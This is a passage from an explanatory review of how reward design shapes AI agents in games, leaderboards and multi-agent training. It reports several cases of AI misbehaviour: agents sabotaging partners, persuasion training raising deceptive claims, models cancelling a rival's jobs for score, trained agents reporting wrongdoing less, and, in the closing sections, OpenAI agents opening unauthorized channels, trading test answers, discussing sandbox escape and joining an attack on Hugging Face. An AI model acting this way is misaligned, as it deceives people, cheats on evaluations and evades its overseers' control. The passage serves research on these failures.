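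In these nine rounds, each new adversary continued from the previous one, whereas AlphaStar reset its main exploiters so that they would find new attacks. Tseng and colleagues regard the lack of diversity in training as a main gap. The Go results show that self-play and training against a single line of adversaries leave serious weaknesses. Both Go papers suggest that training with populations might be more robust, but neither tested it, so it is still unknown whether a full league would have removed those weaknesses.

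### Leagues of programs and language models

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. A program can win by overwriting its opponent's instructions, which would be sabotage in almost any other setting. The damage stays inside the simulated computer, and the opponent's original code is intact for the next battle.

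In each round, the language model proposed changes to existing programs, and the new program that did best against all previous champions became the next frozen champion. Candidates competed for a place only with programs that behaved similarly, which preserved variety. Kumar and colleagues tested the results on human-written programs not used in training. The specialists produced by a single round against one opponent together beat or drew with 283 of 294 human programs, but any one specialist beat only about 28%. With more rounds, the champions did better against human programs in general. Independent runs also produced increasingly similar behaviour, so the growing list of frozen opponents seems to have pushed the programs towards a common all-round strategy.

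*AlphaExploitem* (2026) applies a league to poker and uses Elo ratings to decide which members stay in it. The current agent regularly plays all the members and replaces the lowest-rated one if its own rating is higher. It also trains against its past versions and against simple players with deliberate flaws, because the aim is to win as much as possible from people who play badly. The finished agent is therefore meant to exploit weaknesses, whereas AlphaStar used its exploiters only for training. Because membership depends on ratings, an agent could in principle enter the league by doing well against one overrepresented style, as rock does in a pool full of scissors.

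*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also uses self-play, training one language model as both an attacker, which tries to provoke harmful answers, and a defender, which tries to avoid giving them. The training normalizes advantages separately for the two roles, which the researchers found particularly important. This may help because it compares each sample only with others that had the same task. Suppose the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, and attackers win 80% of the time. The average reward over both roles is 0, so normalizing them together would give an attacker's win an advantage of +1 before scaling. With separate normalization, the same win gets only +0.4, because attackers average 0.6, and a defender's rarer win gets +1.6, because defenders average −0.6.

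*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) likewise trains one model in two roles, a challenger that writes instructions and a solver that answers them. *PopuLoRA* (2026) criticizes methods in which the same network writes problems and uses its own success rate to estimate how hard they are. PopuLoRA instead uses separate populations of teachers and students. Students earn rewards when a checker accepts their answers, and teachers earn rewards for problems that are hard for the student they face. To save memory, all members share one frozen language model, and each trains only a small set of extra parameters. The algorithm also replaces some members, as in population-based training.

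When a teacher is rewarded for difficulty, its reward depends on the student's result, which it can directly affect through its choice of problem. If only failure counted, the best problem would be one that nobody could solve, or one with a wrong answer in the key. In a StarCraft match, the designer wants the opponent to lose, but here the designer wants the student to struggle at first and then learn, so the reward has to distinguish hard problems from impossible ones.

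### A dispute over Chatbot Arena

People also rank finished language models by head-to-head results. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site first used Elo ratings and later the related Bradley-Terry model, which estimates all the ratings together from the recorded votes. Companies advertise their models' positions on its leaderboard.

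In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

Choosing the best of several scores raises the published score even if the versions are identical. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the better of two is on average about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20. A gambler can win a selection round through the same luck. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions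 of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all prompts on the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When they replaced 70% of a model's training data with data from the site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. They also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Removing models changes the pool and can leave too few comparisons to link the remaining models reliably.

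The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Their main points were:

- Any company may test as many versions as the site has capacity for, under a policy public since March 2024. Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025.
- The advantage from choosing the best score is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.
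- The scores of the two identical models had overlapping margins of error, so they were consistent with equal quality.
- ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the experiment does not show that training on the site's data would raise a model's score on the site.

The operators make the stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, and report about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. The operators object that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. They put the gain at 11 points, which corresponds to an expected score of less than 52% against an otherwise equal opponent.

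But the overlapping margins of error do not resolve the complaint about rank, because where many models have similar scores, a few points of luck can move one past several others, as the identical copies showed. New votes remove the luck, but a company with more versions to choose from still has an advantage, since a version that really does please the site's users more will keep its higher score. The operators consider this a benefit, because the site helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that such a model may suit the site's users without being better at anything else.

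Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. The operators did not adopt that limit. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they planned to label its score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. They also promised to mark retired models clearly.

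The companies could gain places by choosing which version to enter and by learning more about the questions, without making a competitor's model worse.

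## Language models trained together in games and markets

Language models on a leaderboard write their answers separately, but models trained in one environment bargain, compete or work together, so each can change the others' rewards. A developer who needs a baseline for one model can use the other players' results in the same game or that model's own results in parallel runs. Unlike a baseline from parallel runs, a baseline from co-players rewards a model when the others lose, even if its own result stays the same.

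### The prisoner's dilemma under three rewards

In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| Alice | Bob | Alice's own points | Alice's points minus Bob's | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | +5 | 5 |
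| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If Alice is rewarded only for her own points, defecting gains her 2 when Bob cooperates and 1 when he defects. Rewarding her for her points minus Bob's raises the gain to 5 in both cases. It also makes the reward 0 for both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so the players lose no reward if cooperation breaks down. If she is rewarded for the sum of their points, defecting lowers her reward by 1 when Bob cooperates and by 3 when he defects.

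Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, but not for players rewarded only for their lead over their opponent. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, while a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns only 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. But the tit-for-tat player in that match earns 9, so the defector finishes 5 points ahead, whereas two tit-for-tat players tie.

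Now suppose Alice and Bob play four one-round games in parallel, and each possible outcome occurs once.

| Outcome | Alice's points | Minus Bob's points | Minus the average of Alice's other three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| Only Alice defects | 5 | +5 | +3.67 |
| Only Bob defects | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | −1.67 |

The last column leaves out Bob's points, and mutual cooperation now scores better than mutual defection. Alice cannot affect the other three games, so subtracting their average gives the same expected update as an absolute reward, as it does for isolated samples. The reward still favors defecting, which averages +1 while cooperating averages −1, because defecting earns more in a single round whatever Bob does.

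### How ordinary training made models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used this kind of parallel comparison to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One model played both sides of each game. The researchers ran games in groups with the same random seed, so every game in a group had the same starting conditions and differed only in what the players did. From a player's return in one game they subtracted the average return in the others. They used three games of ten rounds each:

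- The first was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The prompt called the actions A and B and did not name the game, to make it harder for a model to rely on what it had read about the dilemma.
- In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both players can see all the values. Each player claims a number of items, and if the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.
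- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before they make their claims.

Suppose Bob has the winning hand in Trust-and-Split and claims all ten coins. If Alice claims none, Bob earns 100 points. If Alice also claims ten, each gets five coins, worth 5 points to Alice and 50 to Bob. Alice therefore gains 5 points by claiming the coins, and Bob loses 50. Both players hold the winning hand equally often, so each averages 50 points a round if they leave all the coins to the player with the winning hand, but only 27.5 if both always claim everything.

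In all three games, every model ended up near the greedy payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started out more cooperative and drifted towards defection. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before settling into it, while the Llama and Gemma models did badly at first and then moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained players told each other honestly which hand they held but still claimed all the coins.

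Training reinforced Alice's claim because it earned Alice 5 points, not because the rewards were normalized. The method compared each game with parallel games that the players could not affect, and it subtracted an average without dividing by the group's standard deviation. An absolute reward would therefore have reinforced the claim just as much on average. If the researchers had rewarded Alice's score minus Bob's, the same claim would have been worth 55 points.

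Piche and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. After about 150 updates, the Qwen model began to exploit its opponent, sometimes by misstating which hand beats which. They ran this experiment only once because of the cost.

### Team rewards and reciprocity

When each player was trained on the sum of both players' rewards, the two together earned the maximum possible in Trust-and-Split. But when Piche and colleagues paired these players with greedy ones, the players trained on the sum kept giving up their coins, and the greedy players took the maximum. Training on the sum had given them no reason to protect themselves, because a coin's value counted the same toward their reward whichever player received it.

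The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, an existing method for training agents whose opponents are also learning. It changes the advantage that the algorithm uses for each action. Leaving out the terms that discount distant rounds, the new advantage is

own advantage now + β × (sum of own advantages in earlier rounds) × (other player's advantage now)

where β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose β is 1 and an action costs Alice 1 and gains Bob 3. If the earlier rounds went better than expected for Alice, by a total of 2, the action gets −1 + 2 × 3 = +5, and training reinforces it. If they went worse than expected by 2, it gets −1 − 2 × 3 = −7. Alice therefore learns to help a partner after good rounds and to hurt one after bad rounds. Absolute, relative and team rewards fix the weight on the other player's result in advance, but here it depends on how the game has gone so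 far.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this training produced tit-for-tat. The agents cooperated with one another and with players that always cooperate, and they lost only the first round against players that always defect. In Split No-Comm, they reached about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation, and a single defection could make them defect for the rest of the game. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with cooperators and nearly always defected against greedy players.

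Training succeeded in six of eight runs on Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against the six successful ones, using ordinary rewards. The new agents learned to cooperate because that earned them the most against a partner that retaliates. So selfish rewards can produce cooperation if the partner already responds to how others treat it. All these games had two players, and in a larger group it is harder to retaliate without also hurting those who cooperated.

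### Comparing agents that do different jobs

When the agents in a team have different jobs, the choice of comparison group also affects how noisy training is. Suppose a team makes eight attempts at a question and calls in a repair agent only when an attempt is going badly. Seven attempts succeed. The repair agent works on two of the eight, and one of those fails. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward over all eight attempts is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33.

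| Repair agent's result | Advantage relative to all eight attempts | Advantage relative to the two it worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.4 | +1 |
| Failure | −2.6 | −1 |

The shared average makes the repair agent look bad because it works only on attempts that are already in trouble. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, prove that a mismatch like this inflates the agent's updates. The main factor in their average squared size is

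(agent's variance + (agent's mean − shared mean)²)/shared variance

This value is about 3.6 for the repair agent, but it would be 1 if the algorithm used the agent's own mean and variance. Dr. MAS therefore normalizes each agent's rewards using only the steps in which that agent was active. Compared with plain GRPO, it raised average accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on maths problems and 15.2 on search tasks, and removed most of the sudden jumps in update size.

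Comparison groups need to account for the turn as well as the agent's job. GRPO is designed to compare answers to the same prompt, but after a coder and a tester have exchanged a few messages, no two attempts have the same history. Zhao, Hu and colleagues addressed this in *Stronger-MAS* (2025) with AT-GRPO. At each turn, the acting agent writes four alternative messages from the same history. AT-GRPO compares the four, continues with the best one and repeats the process for the next agent.

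An untrained team of agents using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 17.6% of the problems in CodeContests, a programming benchmark. Training with plain GRPO lowered this to 10.3%, while AT-GRPO raised it to 18.1%. But plain GRPO improved the same model's team from 72% to 99% on small Sudoku puzzles. Zhao and colleagues attribute plain GRPO's failures to bias from averaging over different histories. However, separate attempts cannot affect one another, so by the independence proof, subtracting their average adds noise without changing the expected update. The more likely cause is therefore noise or the division by the standard deviation.

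Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*, deliberately compare responses to different inputs. Their method, MHGPO, trains a team in which one agent rewrites a question into search queries, the next selects useful passages and the last writes the answer. MHGPO bases the reward on the quality of the answer and passes it back to the earlier agents. In one version, the first agent writes several sets of queries and each later agent responds once to each set, so the algorithm compares answers based on different passages. This needs fewer samples than giving every agent several attempts at the same input, and it favours behaviour that helps the whole team succeed. It also increases variance, because a good answerer can score badly after a poor search. To reduce this variance, another version changes which agent makes the several attempts.

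In none of these groups can an agent gain by sabotaging the outputs it is compared with. AT-GRPO's four messages are alternatives written by the same agent, and the attempts that Dr. MAS compares run separately. An incentive to harm a teammate would have to come from the reward itself. In AT-GRPO, both agents get a team reward for a working program, and the tester gets an extra reward if a known correct program passes its tests. If the tester instead earned points whenever the coder failed a test, it could score well by writing tests that no correct program would pass.

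### Agents that wreck a cooperative game

Researchers sometimes deliberately reward an agent for another agent's loss, either to expose that agent's weaknesses or to produce a variety of strategies. AlphaStar's exploiters were rewarded this way, and they had to play StarCraft well to make an opponent lose. In a cooperative game, however, all players share the reward, so the easiest way to lower a partner's reward is to make the whole team fail. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, and define it as behaviour that goes against an agent's own incentive in the underlying game.

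One of their tests used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points for the dishes they serve. A method called adversarial diversity rewards agents for scoring high with their own training partner and low with other partners. The idea is that two pairs that cannot work together must have learned different ways to cook. The agents scored 240 with their own partners and about 1 with others. Videos showed that agents with an unfamiliar partner stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a dish, although the scores alone had looked like success.

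The researchers also changed a coin-collecting game so that both players lost 0.1 points for every step either of them spent on a particular square. Agents trained with an earlier method meant to prevent sabotage learned to use the square when they met a partner they were supposed to do badly with. The same problem appears in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), where agents had to meet at one of four points. An episode ended early if anyone left the area, and some agents learned to leave at once.

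Lauffer and colleagues solved the problem by allowing only policies that are the best response to at least one possible partner. Blocking the dispenser fails this test because it is not the best way to score points with anyone. Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces the rule by splitting the work between two agents:

1. The agent that the researchers want to keep trains only to earn points with a special partner, the manipulator.
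2. The manipulator chooses how to play so that the first agent learns habits that serve the adversarial aim, such as scoring badly with other partners.
3. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

With this change, the Overcooked agents scored 240 both with their own partners and with the others. The small kitchen apparently allowed little variation in strategy, and the earlier low scores had come from sabotage. The method can still find real weaknesses. One agent trained by self-play relied on both cooks moving round each other clockwise, and an adversary that went anticlockwise reduced its score from 240 to 4.6 without sabotaging the game.

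These experiments used game-playing networks rather than language models. They show that subtracting a partner's reward from an agent's own can teach the agent to destroy both rewards, even though the agent started with no hostile aim and the game itself never rewarded harm.

### Models trained to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product from its Amazon description. Another language model played twenty customers with different personalities, who each read both pitches and chose one. The training then made the model more likely to write pitches like the one most customers chose. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. In the other tasks, models wrote campaign statements for political candidates and social media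 posts about news articles.

A separate language model checked the finished messages against the original descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives results for the version with comments. The third column shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, and the last two show the share of messages with false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
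|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The prompts told the models to stay truthful, but deception became more common in five of the six rows. The 188.6% rise that El and Zou report for Qwen on social media is correct, but deception was still rare there. The exception was Llama's posts, which became much more accurate as they became more popular. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased. Some changes were subtle, such as a claim that a watch case was made of silicone when the description did not mention the material. The gains in persuasion carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested, where participants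 chose the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

Persuadable customers could explain the deception even without competition. They saw only the two pitches, so they could not tell whether the case was really made of silicone. If they had rated each pitch separately from 1 to 10, a false but attractive detail would probably have raised the rating as well. Customers who compared two pitches with the product description in front of them could have penalized the lie. The main experiments included neither separate ratings nor informed customers, so they cannot show how much the comparison contributed to the deception.

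The comparison could still matter in two ways. A side-by-side choice always produces a winner, which creates pressure to exaggerate even when both pitches are good, whereas ratings stop rewarding exaggeration once they reach the top of the scale. An invented feature may also make an honest rival look worse by contrast. That would influence the judge without sabotaging the rival, because neither pitch changes the other's text.

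One result suggests that persuasion is not the whole explanation either. With the simpler training method, Qwen's win rate in sales was 50.1%, so training had barely made it more persuasive, yet the share of misleading pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Training a control model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of this increase comes from the extra training itself.

### Rewarding a model for its lead over a rival

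No published experiment seems to have trained the same agents under absolute, relative and team rewards in a setting where the agents could affect one another, though several compare two of the three. In the clearest test of relative reward, the models received the reward rule in a prompt but did not train on it.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave two copies of a model a software release each to finish before a deadline. Written instructions assigned each copy its own release, but the system also let it cancel the other's jobs. Under one reward rule, a copy's score depended only on its own result. Under the other it was

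50 + (own result − other's result)/2

Cancelling the other copy's jobs could reduce that copy's result from 100 to 0, which would add 50 to the saboteur's score under the difference rule and nothing under the own-result rule. Kanchi also varied whether the list of suggested actions included interfering with the other release and whether it stated the effect on the score. When the list omitted interference, no model interfered under either rule, although the tool was still available. The next table shows how many of 52 runs had a model interfere when the list included interference.

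| Model | Own result, effect not stated | Difference, effect not stated | Own result, effect stated | Difference, effect stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 48 |

Each of the three models interfered more often under the difference rule. The increase was large for all three when the list stated the effect, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase was statistically clear when it did not. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not interfere in any of 100 runs, even though interfering would have raised their scores.

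This is good evidence that a relative reward can lead a model to sabotage a rival when the model understands the rule and notices the opportunity, but it does not show what training would do.

### Rewarding a model for its team's success

In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) compared individual and team rewards during training. In one task, each of four small language models received a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order. Under the team reward, every member earned the same score for success, minus a small penalty for the text the team had produced. Under individual rewards, a member earned a score only if its own list was correct.

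Teams trained on the team reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams trained on individual rewards. Under the team reward, most teams settled on having every member send its number to all the others once. Under individual rewards, more and more members waited to read the others' numbers first, and many stopped sending their own. Each member needed the others' numbers to answer, but sending its own did not affect whether they sent theirs, so a team could fail without any member sabotaging another.

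The algorithm compared team rewards across eight teams working on the same problem. It compared individual rewards across all 32 members of those teams, so each member was also compared with its three teammates. This made the individual reward slightly relative. If sending a number turned three teammates' failures into successes, the sender's lead over the average of the other 31 members would fall by about 3/31, or 0.1. Jha and colleagues attribute the silence to the lack of any private benefit from sharing. That is probably the main cause, but their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of this small penalty.

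In a second task, four agents searched separate copies of the same maze, and the first to find the exit ended the search for the whole team. The two rewards led to about the same success rate. The researchers explain that any agent can find the exit alone and that reports from teammates help it do so. But under individual rewards, only the agent that reached the exit scored, so each agent had some reason to mislead the others. The agents may have kept sharing because their training, unlike the training in the number task, started with examples of agents that shared. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so the lack of a difference in the maze is weaker evidence than the large gap in the number task.

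Models can also withhold help for reasons other than rewards. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight language models, without further training, in a setting where they lost nothing by sending information. Some withheld it despite instructions to maximize the group's success.

### Dividing one reward among teammates

A team reward encourages agents to help each other, but it is a noisy signal because each agent's score also depends on everyone else's luck. A common remedy is to credit each agent with the difference between the team's result and an estimate of the result without that agent's contribution. In principle, this gives the agent the same incentive as the team reward, since its own action does not affect the estimate. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that, before training, this kind of credit had 41%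 as much noise as a shared reward with three agents and 9% as much with nine. In teams of nine, agents that learned from it beat otherwise identical agents that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. The paper also tested a winner-takes-all rule in eight small systems where every update could be calculated exactly, and the rule ended with a worse result than the shared reward in all eight.

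*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Park, examines how the way a reward is divided affects cheating. Park trained teams of three language models to solve programming problems. A smaller model read each team's conversation and code and gave a score from 0 to 1, without running any tests. Park then ran the tests to see how far the score exceeded the true success rate.

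| How the smaller model's score reached each agent | True success rate | Score from the smaller model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone received the team's score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Each received the change it had caused in the team's score | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| The smaller model graded each agent separately | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

Crediting each agent with the change it caused nearly eliminated the gap, but separate grades were no better than a shared score. Park suggests that agents can raise a separate grade by looking helpful without improving the code. The smaller model did praise teams for discussion and peer review when their code failed every test.

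It is less clear why crediting each agent with the change it caused in the score worked well, because an agent can also raise the score by impressing the judge. The credited amounts were usually smaller than the full score, and the algorithm multiplied each update by them, so the good result may simply come from smaller updates. However, these teams improved on the training problems about as much as the teams with a shared score, which is evidence against that explanation. The study used one pair of models, 50 test problems and five runs of each version, which justifies a larger test but not adopting the rule. It also did not test a reward for outscoring teammates.

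Developers who use a team reward must still decide which agents belong to the team. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. Every agent received the same advantage, based on the organization's total reward. As training progressed, the agents offered one another more help and reviewed one another's work more often. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% as an organization and 23.8% as a single agent.

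The researchers also tested how the agents responded to wrongdoing. The agents almost always refused to take part at every stage of training. But in two of three scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the wrongdoing to humans as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in the training rewarded reports to people outside the organization, though they did not test this explanation separately.

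## OpenAI's agents that found a way to communicate, 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately found ways to communicate without being given one. Zarov and colleagues, by contrast, gave their agents a way to talk, along with a shared reward. A group's average is a neutral baseline only if samples cannot affect one another, so it would not be neutral for OpenAI's agents.

### Notes between agents in training

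On 12 May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs needed a protein database file that it could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file. It left a note in a service that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find notes like this one and add their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

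Agents often first wrote to shared infrastructure to store something for themselves or to test a system. Other agents found these entries and inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI gives an invented example of a typical message, in which an agent posts its answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19.

OpenAI later searched the agents' written reasoning from one training run used to produce the model that was most active in July. The overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

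The rise does not show whether asking or answering earned the reward. An agent that gets a missing file can finish its task, so absolute, relative and team rewards would all tend to reinforce asking. The agent that answers may gain nothing, and only a team reward would directly reinforce its reply. Serious sharing could also have increased because later agents found more requests to answer.

Agents wrote on public websites too. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) adds that the agents traded answers to a timed test, and that volunteers soon found more such sites. The link to OpenAI rests partly on the names the agents chose.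 Fortune (2026) reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to the company visited the wiki.

### What the agents did in July

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a larger case on OpenAI's premises. In July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model.

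Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

About half of the messages shared information or ideas, mostly about ways to cheat, and about a quarter asked for something. Some agents teamed up with others that had the same task, which they called their "exact duplicates". The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a later duplicate with a larger budget, and that duplicate then directed the work of hundreds of other agents.

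Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget wrote that stopping early would help the team but forfeit its own chance of success. It agreed to stop after other agents urged it to. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and these readers made mistakes, so METR's counts are approximate and its examples may not be typical.

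### How the behaviour compares with each kind of reward

The July runs were evaluations, so they show habits the models already had. OpenAI has not published the reward scheme that produced those habits, and METR's investigation did not cover training, so the case does not directly test any scheme. The agents' behavior can still be compared with what each scheme would have reinforced during earlier training, if helping took no effort and brought nothing in return.

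| What the agent does | Comparison with copies on the same task | Absolute reward | Team reward for all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a copy on the same task | Penalized | Neutral | Reinforced |
| Helps an agent on another task | Neutral | Neutral | Reinforced |
| Gives up its own result to help others | Penalized | Penalized | Reinforced if the others gain more than it loses |

Under the accounting rule, the penalty in the first row grows with the share of copies that benefit. In a group of eight, a hint that raises a copy's chance of success by 30 percentage points lowers the sender's relative score by about 0.04 on average if one other copy uses it, and by 0.3 if all seven others do.

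Agents helped their duplicates and made sacrifices for the group, which fits a team reward best. But this is only weak evidence against a within-group comparison, because most of the discussion concerned tasks that no model had solved. If every sample in a group fails, that comparison does not penalize an agent for sharing ideas that don't work. Absolute reward neither encourages nor discourages help that doesn't lower the helper's own reward, so it would leave in place a habit of helping learned elsewhere.

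### Why the agents helped one another

OpenAI attributes the habit to training with a collaboration tool. Its models learn to divide work among several agents, which exchange information through the tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised a channel, and training then reinforced this behaviour. This explains why the agents looked for partners, and OpenAI cites its review of the training run as support. OpenAI says that collaboration is beneficial in such training, but does not say whether each agent earned its own reward or shared in the team's.

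*An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, an essay written before either report appeared, suggests that agents could learn to help each other even with unrelated tasks if developers reward every agent in a shared workspace with the sum of all their task scores. This is plausible because players trained on a team reward in Piche and colleagues' experiment were generous even to greedy partners. OpenAI also used partly shared rewards years ago to train a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, though that is weak evidence about its language models in 2026.

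The strongest evidence that the agents were trained on team rewards is that some risked their own results. However, many of these agents had little to lose, because they had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. The choices of agents that still had a good chance of passing are more informative. One of them proposed a kind of experiment that would help the group and prepared its own version, but then cancelled it because it judged the risk to its own task too great for the small benefit. This is only one case, and an agent trained on team rewards might make the same choice if the group stood to gain little.

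Another possibility is reciprocity, in which agents help because they expect help in return. But METR found only a few explicit trades, which were a very small share of the messages, and an agent that ends its own run cannot be repaid.

But many agents did have something to gain from the common project. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 hoped to learn about their tasks' scoring or gain access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. An agent rewarded only for its own result could have joined for the first reason. But it would also have had a reason to let hundreds of others do the work and then use what they found, and METR noticed no such free-riding.

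METR notes that some agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to one coordinator. Another agent, asked to take a risk, reasoned that it "should obey collective". Following instructions could explain why agents made sacrifices that did not benefit them and had no clear benefit for the group, but it does not explain the first notes or the agents that volunteered before anyone asked.

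Language models may also have a general tendency to help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that agents with separate objectives often helped one another, even when nothing explicitly rewarded cooperation and the helper did not depend on the agent that asked. Rules that limited agents to their own task reduced this helping more than rules that only redirected requests. So agents can cooperate without currently sharing a reward, although a shared reward in earlier training could still have contributed to the tendency.

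### How to separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once. OpenAI could narrow them down by publishing the reward rule for its multi-agent training and by checking whether unauthorized sharing rose after that training began. Controlled experiments could also help distinguish between them.

| Experiment | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
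| Train one copy of a model with a collaboration tool and another without it | Habits from the tool | The first more often looks for partners when the tool is off |
| Train two copies with the tool, one on individual rewards and one on team rewards | Shared rewards | The second more often gives up its own result |
| Compare agents that will meet again with agents that will not | Reciprocity | Agents help less when nobody can repay them |
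| Present the same need as an order or as a plain fact | Following instructions | The order produces more help, even when the benefit is the same |

In each experiment, some agents should have a good chance of completing their own task, so that they give something up by helping others. The researchers should also vary whether the agents that need help have the same task as the agents that could help them. A model trained only on comparisons within a group might learn to withhold help from copies of itself on the same task while still helping agents on other tasks.

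METR could not run such tests on the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more generally that current evaluations do not measure how agents tend to behave in groups.

### Anthropic's agents with incompatible tasks

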